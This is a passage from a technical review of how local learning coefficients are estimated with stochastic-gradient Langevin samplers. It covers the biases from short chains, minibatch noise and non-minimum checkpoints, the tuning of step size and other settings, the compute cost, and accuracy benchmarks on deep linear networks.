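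The real chains showed signs of the same problem. Ji and colleagues examined 20,654 estimates where only one attention head or feed-forward layer could move, comparing the first half of each estimate's 60 retained draws with the second. The loss was still rising in 90.5% of the estimates. Averaging only the retained draws, rather than all steps, typically made the estimate 1.9 times larger. The ranking of components hardly changed, though, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. Stopping early distorts the size of an estimate more than it distorts comparisons between estimates made in the same way.

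A small step size ε can also mean that γ has little effect, because the pull towards w* takes about 1/(εγ) steps to act along a flat direction. Ji and colleagues used a step size of 5×10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.1 for their full-model chains, so the pull would need around two million steps to take full effect, but the chains had 210. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used a step size of 5×10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.01, which also gives two million steps, in chains of 4,000.

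Such chains stay near the checkpoint because they are stopped after a limited number of steps. In a flat direction, each step's noise adds about ε to the variance of the parameters, so stopping after s steps restricts them about as much as a γ of 1/(εs) would. This equivalent γ is roughly 950 for the Pythia chains and 5 for the regression chains, far above the values the researchers set. Making γ ten times larger in either study would have changed little, but doubling the number of steps could have changed the estimate as well as its precision. Anyone comparing published estimates therefore needs to know the chain length and step size as well as nβ and γ.

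### Minibatch noise

The random error in the minibatch gradient adds to the noise that the sampler injects on purpose. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² along some direction and the minibatch holds m examples, the combined noise has a variance larger than intended by a factor of

1 + ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)

The chain's spread in that direction grows by the same factor, and so does the direction's contribution to the estimate.

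For a model whose predictions match the data, σ² equals the curvature μ. At the step size used above, the excess in the steepest direction is then about 0.1 × nβ/m. With minibatches of 1,000 examples, the excess is a tolerable 10% at nβ = 1,000. At nβ = 100,000, the noise variance is 11 times what it should be, and the third setting returns about 6,600 instead of 995.

Using minibatches 100 times larger would fix this, as would taking steps 100 times smaller in a chain 100 times longer. Either way, the sampler has to process 100 times as many examples. Based on curvature alone, the third setting seemed to need only twice as many steps as the second, so minibatch noise accounts for nearly all of the extra compute that a high nβ requires in this example.

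Chen and Murfet report that researchers moved away from Watanabe's β = 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other values. They justify the change with a theorem of Watanabe's that also covers β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1. However, the theorem describes what happens as n grows with β₀ fixed. With a million examples, the low value nβ = 30, a common choice, corresponds to a β₀ of about 0.0004, and the theorem does not give the number of examples needed for so small a constant.

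### Checkpoints that are not minima

Everything so far assumed that w* is a minimum. If a mid-training checkpoint is on a slope instead, the chain can move to a lower loss than it started with. The average rise in loss, and therefore the estimate, may then be negative, although λ itself never can be.

Ji and colleagues give the formula for one parameter. Let the loss be ½(u − b)², so that its minimum is at b, and let the checkpoint be at 0. The ideal estimate is

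λ̂ = nβ/(2(nβ + γ)) − (nβ)²b²(nβ + 2γ)/(2(nβ + γ)²)

The first term is the usual quadratic formula. The second is nβ times the amount by which the loss falls as the chain's average position moves towards b. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and b = 0.1, the checkpoint's loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, but the estimate is −4.5 instead of ½.

When γ is small, the second term is close to nβ times the whole gap between the checkpoint's loss and the minimum. In a large network, the estimate therefore turns negative roughly when the chain can lower the loss by more than λ/(nβ). For λ = 50, this threshold is 1.7 at nβ = 30 but only 0.0007 at Watanabe's choice of β for a million examples, a reduction that almost any unfinished training run could still achieve.

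One might expect a stronger pull to solve this, since it stops the chain from sliding as far. In the formula above, though, the estimate is negative whenever nβ·b² is greater than (nβ + γ)/(nβ + 2γ), and this fraction falls from 1 to ½ as γ increases. A stronger pull makes a negative estimate smaller without making it positive, and it can even tip a slightly positive one below zero. Cai's expansion for a network with many parameters leads to the same conclusion. Under a tight pull, the estimate is approximately

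(nβ/γ) · (½ Σᵢ μᵢ − nβ·‖g‖²)

where g is the gradient of the loss at the checkpoint. The strength γ scales the whole expression and has no influence on its sign. Lowering nβ does, because the slope term grows with the square of nβ and the curvature term only in proportion to it.

Cai measured at nβ = 10,000 how large the effect can be in five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The table gives the average estimate at three points in training. All three rows use the same sampled average. The first row subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from it, as in the standard formula, and the other two subtract a different loss.

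| Loss subtracted | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| The lowest loss on the same chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| The lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

At epoch 1 the sampled loss averaged 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79. The standard estimate stayed negative up to epoch 8 and then rose, while the other two versions fell throughout. A reader might conclude from the first row alone that the networks were becoming more complex, or from either of the other rows that they were becoming less complex.

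Positive estimates can have the same problem. If curvature contributes 500 and the slope subtracts 400, the estimate is 100, which looks normal. When the slope later flattens, the estimate rises to 500 even though the curvature hasn't changed. A rising estimate early in training is therefore weak evidence of new structure unless one also checks how far the sampled loss dropped below the checkpoint's loss.

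*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* used ten chains of 10,000 steps for each solution and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. This was needed because, with a badly chosen step size, chains that started from high-loss solutions sometimes moved to a lower-loss one. Smaller steps also helped but required longer chains. The rule makes sense for a solution close to a minimum, where a drop in loss means that the chain has escaped. On a steady slope, every chain moves downhill, and the rule could discard them all.

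Chen and Murfet's result suggests why mid-training estimates often look sensible. A network that has learned the strong patterns in its data but not yet the weak ones may be close to a minimum for the simplified data, though not for the real data. If the estimate is insensitive to the weak patterns, the remaining slope has little effect on it. This explanation depends on their assumption about gradients, and it does not apply to a checkpoint like Cai's first one, where the networks had learned little of the task.

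Researchers working on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime) tried to remove the slope by computing the gradient at each checkpoint and letting the sampler move only at right angles to it. To first order, moving in these directions doesn't lower the loss. For a quadratic bowl the correction is exact, and negative estimates disappear. The method excludes one direction out of thousands and adds little compute and memory. It requires one gradient computation at the start of each chain, 4 bytes per parameter to store that gradient, and a projection at every step.

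In a test at 25 evenly spaced checkpoints of a small network, removing the slope of the loss at w* made the curve of estimates more robust. The estimates closely followed the loss on held-out examples, although the sampler used only training data. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the training loss was changing over the same period and could account for some of the rise in the estimates. These checkpoints also had no exact values to compare the estimates with, and the estimates remained sensitive to the sampler's settings. In a real network, the chain can still reach lower loss, because removing the slope at w* doesn't affect directions in which the loss curves downward, and the gradient changes direction as the chain moves away from w*.

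## Choosing the settings and the cost of the search

When the true λ is unknown, researchers choose the sampler's settings by looking for chains that behave well. Much of the published advice on what counts as good behavior comes from deep linear networks, where Lau and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact values. Furman and Lau, who published an earlier version of the advice, liken this to experimental physics, where researchers test a procedure on known answers before applying it where the answer is unknown. Applying this advice to language models assumes that their chains go wrong in the same ways.

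*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that the step size ε should be large enough for the estimate to settle within the chain, but not so large that the chain diverges. Within that limit, γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to a better solution, and β should be as large as possible up to Watanabe's 1/log n. These aims conflict, since a larger β needs longer chains. In practice, the paper replaces n/log n with m/log m, where m is the minibatch size, which gives nβ = 22 for its language model.

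That model used minibatches of 100, the largest that fit in memory. In the regression model, several minibatch sizes gave almost the same estimate. This may not hold at a high nβ, where minibatch noise matters much more.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used preconditioned SGLD to estimate the coefficient for nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table lists their settings for the largest model next to those of the earlier work.

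| Network | ε | nβ | γ | Minibatch | Steps per chain | Checkpoint used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, 100M linear | 2×10⁻⁸ | 72,400 | 1 | 500 | 50,000 | none (one setting per size class) |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 2×10⁻⁷ | about 4,600 | 1 | 2,048 | 2,500–3,000 | not stated |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language | 0.001 | 22 | 100 or 200 | 100 | 200 | not stated separately |
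| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 0.0003 | about 67 | about 67 | 1,024 | 5,000 | final, then some earlier ones |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 32 | 100 | not stated |

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which determines nβ for each of their networks. Neither they nor Urdshals and colleagues state how many settings they tried. Hoogland and colleagues plot the results of a grid sweep but do not list the grid in the text. Some of their reported settings are also inconsistent. For the two-layer language model, γ is 100 in the text and 200 in the table. For the regression model, the listed values imply an nβ of about 67, but their rule gives 148. Checking the published code would help anyone reproducing these curves.

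### Searching for a stable region

The step sizes in the table differ by a factor of up to 50,000, but the product of ε and nβ varies much less, from 0.0009 to 0.022 in the four rows without preconditioning. Half of this product acts as the sampler's learning rate, since it sets how far a given gradient moves the parameters in one step.

Hoogland and colleagues therefore searched over three combined quantities: ε·nβ/2, which scales the gradient; ε·γ/2, which scales the pull towards w*; and ε, which is the variance of the noise. This makes the search easier to interpret. If the loss is a quadratic bowl centred on w* and the gradients are exact, the noise level affects neither the estimate nor whether the chain diverges when the other two quantities are fixed. The estimate stays the same because doubling ε doubles the average rise in loss but halves nβ, so the two changes cancel.

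If the estimate changes with the noise level, one of these conditions has failed. With too much noise, the chain can leave the region where the loss is bowl-shaped. With too little, the random errors in the minibatch gradients can outweigh the injected noise. A slope at the checkpoint also makes the estimate depend on ε.

The usual next step is to look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate barely changes. This works only if the chains are long enough, as a calculation for the hypothetical network in the previous section shows. That network has 1,000 steep directions and 1,000 shallow ones. At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would return 750. The table gives the expected estimate from draws at the end of a chain.

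| Step size, as a fraction of the value where the chain diverges | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 493 | 638 |
| 0.01 | 524 | 754 |
| 0.1 | 693 | 805 |
| 0.3 | 941 | 964 |
| 0.5 | 1,244 | 1,249 |

With long chains, the estimate changes least between 0.01 and 0.1, where it is also closest to 750. With short chains, it changes least between 0.001 and 0.01, where it includes the steep directions but hardly any of the shallow ones. A user who ran only the short chains would find the estimate stable at about 500 and might well accept it.

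The estimates in both columns also cross the network's true λ of 1,000 at a step size between 0.3 and 0.5, but only because the error from large steps happens to offset the bias from γ. Tuning against a known answer can therefore select a bad setting. Something like this may have happened in *From Global to Local*, where plain SGLD's average error was near zero only at step sizes where many of its runs failed numerically.

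A sweep over γ can also give a false plateau if the chains are too short for γ's pull to take effect, as in Ji and colleagues' runs on Pythia-1B. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the pull takes effect within about ten steps, and the chains run for 200.

### What each diagnostic catches and misses

**A flat loss trace.** Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, then discarding everything before that point. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. A trace can show that a chain is clearly too short, but scatter can hide a slow climb, as in the previous section's 210-step example. Averaging the traces of 20 chains in that example would reduce the scatter from about 25 to about 6 and make the climb of 10 easier to see.

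Hoogland and colleagues plot the running average of the estimate instead, which makes divergence, slow convergence and escapes easier to recognize. But the running average lags behind the loss. If the loss approaches its final level with a time constant of 50 steps, the average over the first 200 steps is still about 25% too low.

**Agreement between chains.** Comparing chains reveals when a single chain has escaped or become unstable. Agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because all chains start from the same w* and can all be too low by the same amount. The standard convergence tests in statistics work best when chains start far apart and then meet. Disagreement is not always a problem. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, single chains differed widely, but repeating the ten-chain estimate with new random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training.

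The step size should be small enough that the sampler does not diverge. Step sizes far above the stability limit produce enormous losses or NaN, the marker for an undefined number. Moderately large steps produce finite estimates that are too high. Since λ cannot exceed half the parameter count, any estimate above that value must be wrong, but this check rules out few bad estimates in a large model. For Pythia-6.9B, half the parameter count is 3.45 billion, while Urdshals and colleagues' estimates are in the hundreds.

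A step size that is too large is easier to detect with some samplers than with others. *From Global to Local* reports that for an attention head in a small language model, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning returned NaN when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no obvious warning.

One check on the settings is that they produce no negative estimates, which can occur when a chain reaches points with lower loss than the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, but warn that these changes can leave the neighbourhood underexplored or outweigh the gradient. If the problem persists, they recommend keeping the pull strength γ between 1 and 10, gradually lowering the step size ε and lengthening the chain to compensate. The check detects checkpoints where a steep slope makes the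 estimate negative, but not those where the slope lowers the estimate and leaves it positive. It also can't detect positive estimates that are too high.

**The Metropolis acceptance rate.** SGLD accepts every move, but one can still calculate how often an exact sampler, which rejects some moves, would have accepted them. Lau and colleagues recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance probability of 0.9 to 0.95, calculated at perhaps one step in twenty. Each calculation needs about one extra forward and backward pass on the same minibatch, so this adds roughly 5% to the compute. In their appendix, they mistakenly advise increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, but low acceptance calls for a smaller one.

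The acceptance rate can reveal steps that are too large well before the chain diverges, but not steps that are too small, because an exact sampler accepts almost all tiny moves even if the chain has barely left w*. The same rate also corresponds to different errors in the estimate for different models, because it depends on the combined error across all directions. In a bowl with 10 equally steep directions, a rate of 0.9 corresponds to an estimate about 13% too high. The estimate is 2.6% too high with 1,000 directions and 0.25% too high with a million. Tuning the sampler to a rate of 0.9 on a large model may therefore make the steps much smaller than the estimate requires, so that longer chains are needed.

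None of the five diagnostics tests whether γ and nβ are suitable. With a small enough step size, even the most biased setting in the previous section would pass them all.

### One setting for the whole run or one per checkpoint

All three groups kept the settings fixed across the checkpoints of a run. Lau and colleagues ran one calibration for each set of ResNet18 experiments and used the result for every checkpoint of every training run in the set. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only within one model at one setting, because they hypothesize that the effect of nβ does not distort comparisons between training steps.

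The main argument for keeping nβ and γ fixed across checkpoints is that changing either one changes what the estimate measures. At the rate Ji and colleagues found for the components of Pythia-1B, doubling nβ between two neighbouring checkpoints would raise the estimated coefficient by about 50%, and a reader could easily mistake the jump for a new stage of training.

Settings tuned at one checkpoint can fail at others. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work well at the end of training can diverge earlier, so they tested theirs on a subset of earlier checkpoints.

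Using the same ε throughout training can also create false changes in the estimate without any visible failure. Suppose the hypothetical network starts with ε at a tenth of the diverging step size and uses chains of 100,000 steps. If the steepest curvatures then grow fivefold during training, the same ε becomes half the diverging value, and the estimate rises from about 805 to 1,250 even though the true λ has not changed. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model provides some evidence against this explanation for their curve. From about training step 20,000, its curvature fell while the estimate kept rising, and later the curvature rose again while the estimate was falling.

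Urdshals and colleagues got a very large estimate for Pythia-14M at training step 90,000. They suspected instability in the original training run and excluded the checkpoint from most of their comparisons. One of their methods for compressing the model also failed at this checkpoint, which suggests that the weights were unusual. Without that second result, it would be hard to tell whether the large estimate came from an unusual checkpoint or an unsuitable step size.

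A reasonable compromise is to keep nβ and γ fixed and adjust only the step size and chain length. Adjusting these two does not change the ideal estimate, so it causes a jump only if one of the settings samples badly. Running both the old and new settings at the checkpoint where the switch happens measures the jump directly and takes one extra estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so that all chains receive the same noise and, at a fixed minibatch size, the same sequence of data. The curve becomes smoother because neighbouring estimates share much of their random error, so its smoothness is not evidence that each estimate is precise. The curve's overall shape stayed the same in their test.

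### The price of a search

Suppose a researcher tries six step sizes, five values of nβ and three of γ. Testing all 90 settings at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint takes 270 estimates. One pass over all 154 Pythia checkpoints takes 154 estimates, so the search would use 64% of the combined compute.

Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. At that rate, the search would take 945 GPU-hours and the full pass 539. With the much shorter chains that Ji and colleagues used on Pythia-1B, an estimate takes about four minutes, so the search would take 19 hours and the full pass 11.

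Lau and colleagues, by contrast, say that tuning made no significant difference to their total compute. They had 208 ResNet18 training runs with roughly 20 to 50 checkpoints each, so they could use a few calibration runs for thousands of estimates. Someone studying a single training run of a large model cannot spread the tuning compute across many runs.

The full grid is rarely necessary, because one can choose nβ and γ in advance, as part of deciding what to measure, and search only over step sizes. Six step sizes at three checkpoints take 18 estimates, or 63 GPU-hours for Pythia-6.9B. Many of these runs can stop early, because a chain diverges quickly when its step size is far too large. If the step size is 10% above the limit, the displacement in the steepest direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and is about 9,000 times its initial size after 50 steps.

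Checking for slow convergence takes more compute, since it requires chains much longer than those of the final run. One estimate with chains ten times the normal length at each of the three checkpoints uses as much compute as 30 ordinary estimates. The step-size search brings the total to 48 ordinary estimates, a little under a third of the full pass.

### Tuning on a smaller model

Searching for settings on a smaller model could save most of this compute, but only if those settings also work on the larger model. At equal chain lengths, 270 estimates for Pythia-70M take about as much compute as three for Pythia-6.9B.

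The step size, at least, does not transfer unchanged, so Lau and colleagues retuned it for each size of linear network. Even within a size class, a single setting gave a range of acceptance rates, with a tail of low values that may indicate instability. They suggest that μ-parameterization might help, but leave testing it to future work. This method scales a network's weights and learning rates with its width so that the best learning rate stays about the same.

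The step sizes that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia follow a rough pattern.

| Pythia model | Step size | Steps per chain | Step size × parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | 14,000 |
| 70M | 3×10⁻⁴ | 200 | 21,000 |
| 410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 41,000 |
| 1B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 100 | 30,000 |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28,000 |
| 6.9B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 21,000 |

The last column stays within a factor of three while the model grows almost 500-fold, so the step size is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters. In the linear networks, the step size fell only 25-fold while the parameter count grew 100,000-fold. At that rate, the step size would fall about sixfold between the smallest and largest Pythia models, but Urdshals and colleagues reduced it by a factor of 333. The two groups used different samplers, inverse temperatures and kinds of network, so neither pattern is a safe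 rule for a new model.

Urdshals and colleagues kept nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for all nine models, but this does not show that the values transfer. Individual weights are usually smaller in wider networks, so the same γ allows larger moves relative to the weights. Step size and the number of steps also decreased together, so their product, which governs how far a chain can explore, fell from 0.2 for the smallest model to 0.0003 for the largest. Preconditioning may partly offset this by enlarging the steps where gradients are small, but the estimates for different model sizes still come from quite different sampling conditions.

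None of these works tunes the sampler on a small model, applies the settings to a larger one and compares the result with that of a separate search on the larger model. Until someone does, a small model can help narrow the range of nβ and γ, but the step size and chain length need testing on the large model.

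## Accuracy on networks whose coefficient is known

Researchers check LLC estimates on deep linear networks because the exact λ is known for them. Such a network multiplies its input by a product of matrices, so a one-layer network can express the same functions. The loss is still degenerate because many sets of factors have the same product.

Aoyagi's formula of 2024 covers layers of any width. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates it and adds bias terms. If all N matrices are d × d and the product that the network should learn has rank r, the formula without biases reduces to

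λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N)

plus a rounding correction of at most N/16. It takes r(2d − r) numbers to specify a matrix of rank r, and each of them adds 1/2 to λ. The product's other (d − r)² degrees of freedom have to stay at zero. Each of these adds 1/2 in a one-layer network, 3/8 with two layers and close to 1/4 with many. For two layers of one weight each and a target of zero, the formula gives 3/8 plus a correction of 1/8, which matches the 1/2 found earlier for the loss a²b².

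The table applies the formula to networks of width 1,000 that learn a matrix of rank 500.

| Layers | Parameters | Half the parameter count | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | 1 million | 468,750 |
| 10 | 10 million | 5 million | 443,750 |
| 40 | 40 million | 20 million | 439,065 |

The coefficient falls slightly with depth, while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. An estimator that only tracked network size would give an estimate about 45 times too high in the last row.

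### Making a test network

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among the parameter settings that solve the task, and other solutions can have a higher λ. If nine of the ten-layer network's matrices are invertible and the tenth has rank 500, small changes to the tenth can alter each of the product's million entries independently. The data therefore constrain a million directions, so λ at this solution is 500,000, which is 13% above the value in the table.

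In the first large test, Furman and Lau generated networks with a random number of layers, a random width for each layer and random weights, and with probability one half they reduced a matrix to a random lower rank. They used each network's own outputs on random inputs as the correct answers, so its weights were an exact minimum of the loss. They then compared λ̂ with the value from Aoyagi's formula, which is the smallest λ among the solutions. They expected the λ of a random solution to be close to this value but were not certain, so some estimates may look too high without being wrong.

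Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland removed this ambiguity in *From Global to Local* (July 2025, revised 2026), using results by Lehalleur and Rimányi on the geometry of the solutions. Their benchmark has two kinds of minimum. At a "special" minimum, λ equals Aoyagi's value. They construct one by starting with N identical diagonal matrices, each with r ones followed by zeros on the diagonal, and multiplying every layer by random invertible matrices that cancel between neighbouring layers. This makes the weights look less artificial and leaves λ unchanged. Each random matrix stretches or shrinks any direction by at most a factor of 1.65, which keeps the weights at a reasonable size.

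A "generic" minimum is built by giving each layer a random rank and shuffling its rows and columns. The exact λ then depends on the rank of the product of each run of consecutive layers, and finding it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so quickly that tests on generic minima stop at about 10,000 parameters.

| Size class | Layers | Width | Networks, Furman and Lau | Networks, *From Global to Local* |
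|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 2–5 | 5–50 | 99 | 100 (named "generic") |
| 10K | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100 | – |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 100 | 100 |
| 1M | 5–20 or 2–20 | 100–1,000 | 99 | 100 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 93 | 100 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 54 | 100 |

The class names are approximate. With equal widths, a network in the largest class can have from 500,000 to 360 million parameters, and the average is about 75 million.

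Both groups score an estimate by its relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low.

### The first large test

The original 2023 preprint on the estimator recovered known coefficients only for toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau extended the comparison to models with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates followed the exact values across all six size classes. Lau and colleagues later included these results in their own paper. The estimates stayed accurate when the chains started from weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training instead of the weights that had generated the data. This matters because the same training data are then used both to find the minimum and to measure λ.

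There are reasons to be cautious about how accurate these estimates are. The main plot has logarithmic axes that span several orders of magnitude, where an error of 20% would be hard to see, although Furman and Lau also plot each size class on a linear scale. Some chains diverged, and those networks are missing from the results. The data also contained no noise, so at the true weights the network makes no errors, every example has a gradient of zero, and minibatch noise stays small nearby. Text is never perfectly predictable, so a language model's minibatches are noisier. The later benchmark adds random noise to the answers.

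The comparison with an exact sampler also used noise-free data. Its ReLU network had only 850 parameters, and both samplers started at the true weights with a step size of 10⁻⁵. Their close agreement shows that SGLD's minibatches and lack of an accept-or-reject step added little error in this case. It doesn't show that the chains ran long enough, because both started from the same point. SGLD's speed advantage is small on small datasets. With 100 examples, a full-gradient step processes only about three times as many examples as an SGLD step.

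In their last test, Furman and Lau applied the ReLU rescaling from the first section, which leaves the true λ unchanged. Their estimate also stayed the same, within statistical error, as they varied the scaling factor α over eight orders of magnitude. However, they needed a preconditioner. With α = 10, the curvature rises 100-fold in one layer and falls 100-fold in the other, so plain SGLD could need up to 10,000 times as many steps.

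They set the preconditioner by hand, using the known α. The resulting step sizes exactly undo the rescaling, so the chain makes the same moves as before, apart from the pull towards w*. The result therefore confirms that the method is consistent, but a practical sampler has to learn suitable step sizes from the gradients.

### Five samplers on the same networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four alternatives.

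| Sampler | Difference from plain SGLD | Extra numbers stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | none | 0 |
| SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning | smaller steps for parameters with large recent gradients | 1 |
| AdamSGLD | the same, and it averages the gradient over recent steps | 2 |
| SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) | momentum with fixed friction | 1 |
| SGNHT (stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) | momentum with friction that adapts to the chain's speed | 1 |

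Storing one extra 32-bit number per parameter takes 0.4 GB for a network of 100 million parameters. RMSProp preconditioning adds about ten operations per parameter per step, compared with 3,000 for the forward and backward pass on 500 examples.

An idealized case shows why preconditioning helps. Suppose each curved direction corresponds to a single parameter and the model's predictions match the data. The typical size of a parameter's gradient is then proportional to the square root of its curvature. RMSProp divides the step size by this typical gradient, which reduces a 1,000-fold spread in curvature to about 32-fold. The chain can be shorter by a similar factor. In real networks, most directions involve many parameters, so the gain should be smaller.

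All the samplers ran single chains of 50,000 steps and, except for the step size, used the same settings as Furman and Lau used for their largest networks. At these settings, one chain for an average network in the largest class takes about 1.1×10¹⁶ FLOP. Testing all five samplers on 100 such networks at a single step size would take 6.5 days at 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured the average relative error, its standard deviation across networks, the share of chains that returned NaN, and how often two estimates were in the same order as the exact values. They plot these measures against the step size but do not tabulate the errors. All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size, but some needed a more precisely chosen step size than others.

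In the 10M class, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, and their estimates varied less for a given average error. Plain SGLD's average estimate was accurate only where many of its chains were failing. The pattern was the same in the 1M class. The two adaptive samplers also did best in the 100M class, though by a narrower margin, and their advantage was less clear in the 100K class.

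Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp over Adam mainly because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's estimates jump orders of magnitude above half the parameter count and the loss trace spikes. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss trace. This matters for networks whose λ is unknown, because nobody can check the error directly.

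The two adaptive samplers also ordered the estimates correctly over a wider range of step sizes, especially in larger networks, including step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging for training curves, which depend more on comparisons than on absolute values. However, the ordering task was fairly easy, because λ in the largest class can range from about 64,000 to 4.2 million by Aoyagi's formula, while neighbouring checkpoints of one run may differ by a few percent or less.

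Part of each estimate's error does not depend on the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the loss on a chain's first minibatch as the loss at w*. Because the answers contain noise, this adds the error in Lₙ(w*) described earlier.

### Where preconditioning is less accurate

All the results for networks with 100,000 or more parameters come from special minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland found a different ranking at generic minima in the smallest networks, where both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated λ. These samplers overestimated it mildly or not at all at special minima. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but too low at special ones, and larger steps mostly caused more failures. The two momentum methods, SGHMC and SGNHT, appeared to do best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain the adaptive samplers' bias or say whether it persists in larger networks.

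The bias could distort the curve of estimated λ over training, because the error may change between checkpoints even if the sampler stays the same. If a network moves from a generic minimum to a special one, the true λ may fall. Both samplers would exaggerate the fall, plain SGLD because it underestimates λ at the special minimum, and the preconditioned version because it overestimates λ at the generic one. No one has tested this directly.

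The benchmark's one nonlinear check used a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficient of individual heads over training and showed the results for one of them. They ran plain and preconditioned SGLD at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³. With preconditioning, the curves were more consistent across step sizes and the loss traces had fewer spikes. The head's true coefficient is unknown, so these results don't show whether preconditioning also made the estimates more accurate.

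In the same check, training the small transformer took about an hour on a TPUv4, one of Google's AI processors. Each curve took about 15 minutes on the same hardware, so the eight curves together took about twice as long as the training.

### Accuracy without a proof

No theorem explains why these samplers work on deep linear networks. The known guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly as the parameters move away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so the condition holds only for a single layer. The deepest networks in the benchmark have a loss of degree 80.

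SGLD can diverge on the loss u⁴. Without noise or a pull, one step changes u to u·(1 − 2ε·nβ·u²). If ε·nβ is 0.01, any step from beyond u = 10 overshoots the minimum and lands farther out than it started. A chain at u = 11 reaches distances of about 16, 61, 4,400 and 1.7 billion in the next four steps. Reducing the step size moves this threshold outwards but does not remove it, and noise gives the chain some chance of crossing it at every step. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden proved in 2011 that samplers of this type diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. As the steps get smaller, the average distance the chain reaches within a fixed time (the number of steps times the step size) grows without limit.

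This is compatible with the good results because the theorem concerns an average over all possible runs. Very rare runs that reach enormous values can make that average diverge, while a typical chain that starts at a minimum may never come near the region that produces them. A useful guarantee would have to cover these typical chains, which stay near the minimum. Watanabe's result that the estimate is unbiased for large n does not provide this guarantee, since it assumes exact sampling from a bounded region and the Gaussian pull has no boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem to determine which region the chains effectively explore.

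### What linear networks leave untested

Even the special minima of a deep linear network lack some of the degeneracy that other models can have. In these networks, λ always equals half the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in general half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss u⁴ has a codimension of 1, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. If a transformer has many directions in which the loss grows this slowly, success on linear networks does not show that the sampler can measure them.

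The accuracy tests also start from exact minima or from the end of training, but most checkpoints in a training curve come earlier. In their one experiment on earlier checkpoints, Furman and Lau trained linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from small random weights, which makes a network learn its target one rank at a time. At each checkpoint they replaced the correct answers with the network's current outputs, which made the checkpoint an exact minimum. The estimate rose whenever the training loss dropped to a new level.

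The exact λ does not rise with it, though. Random weights almost surely have full rank, and as long as every hidden layer has at least five units, small changes to them can alter all 25 entries of the product independently, so λ is 12.5 at every checkpoint. Before the network learns a given rank, some of these 25 directions have very low curvature, and a chain of 100 steps probably misses them. The estimate detects learning in this experiment because the curvature changes, while λ stays the same.

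Exact tests on nonlinear networks may become possible, because Aoyagi has extended the formula to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The method groups the hidden units by the inputs that activate them, treats each group as a linear network and adds up the groups' coefficients. Neither of the large tests used these values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) concerns bounds instead of exact values. An upper bound can show that an estimate is too high, but it can't detect the low estimates caused by chains that are too short.

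## The cost of covering a whole training run

Covering a training run multiplies the tokens that one estimate needs:

total tokens = tokens per estimate × checkpoints × parts of the network × datasets × training runs

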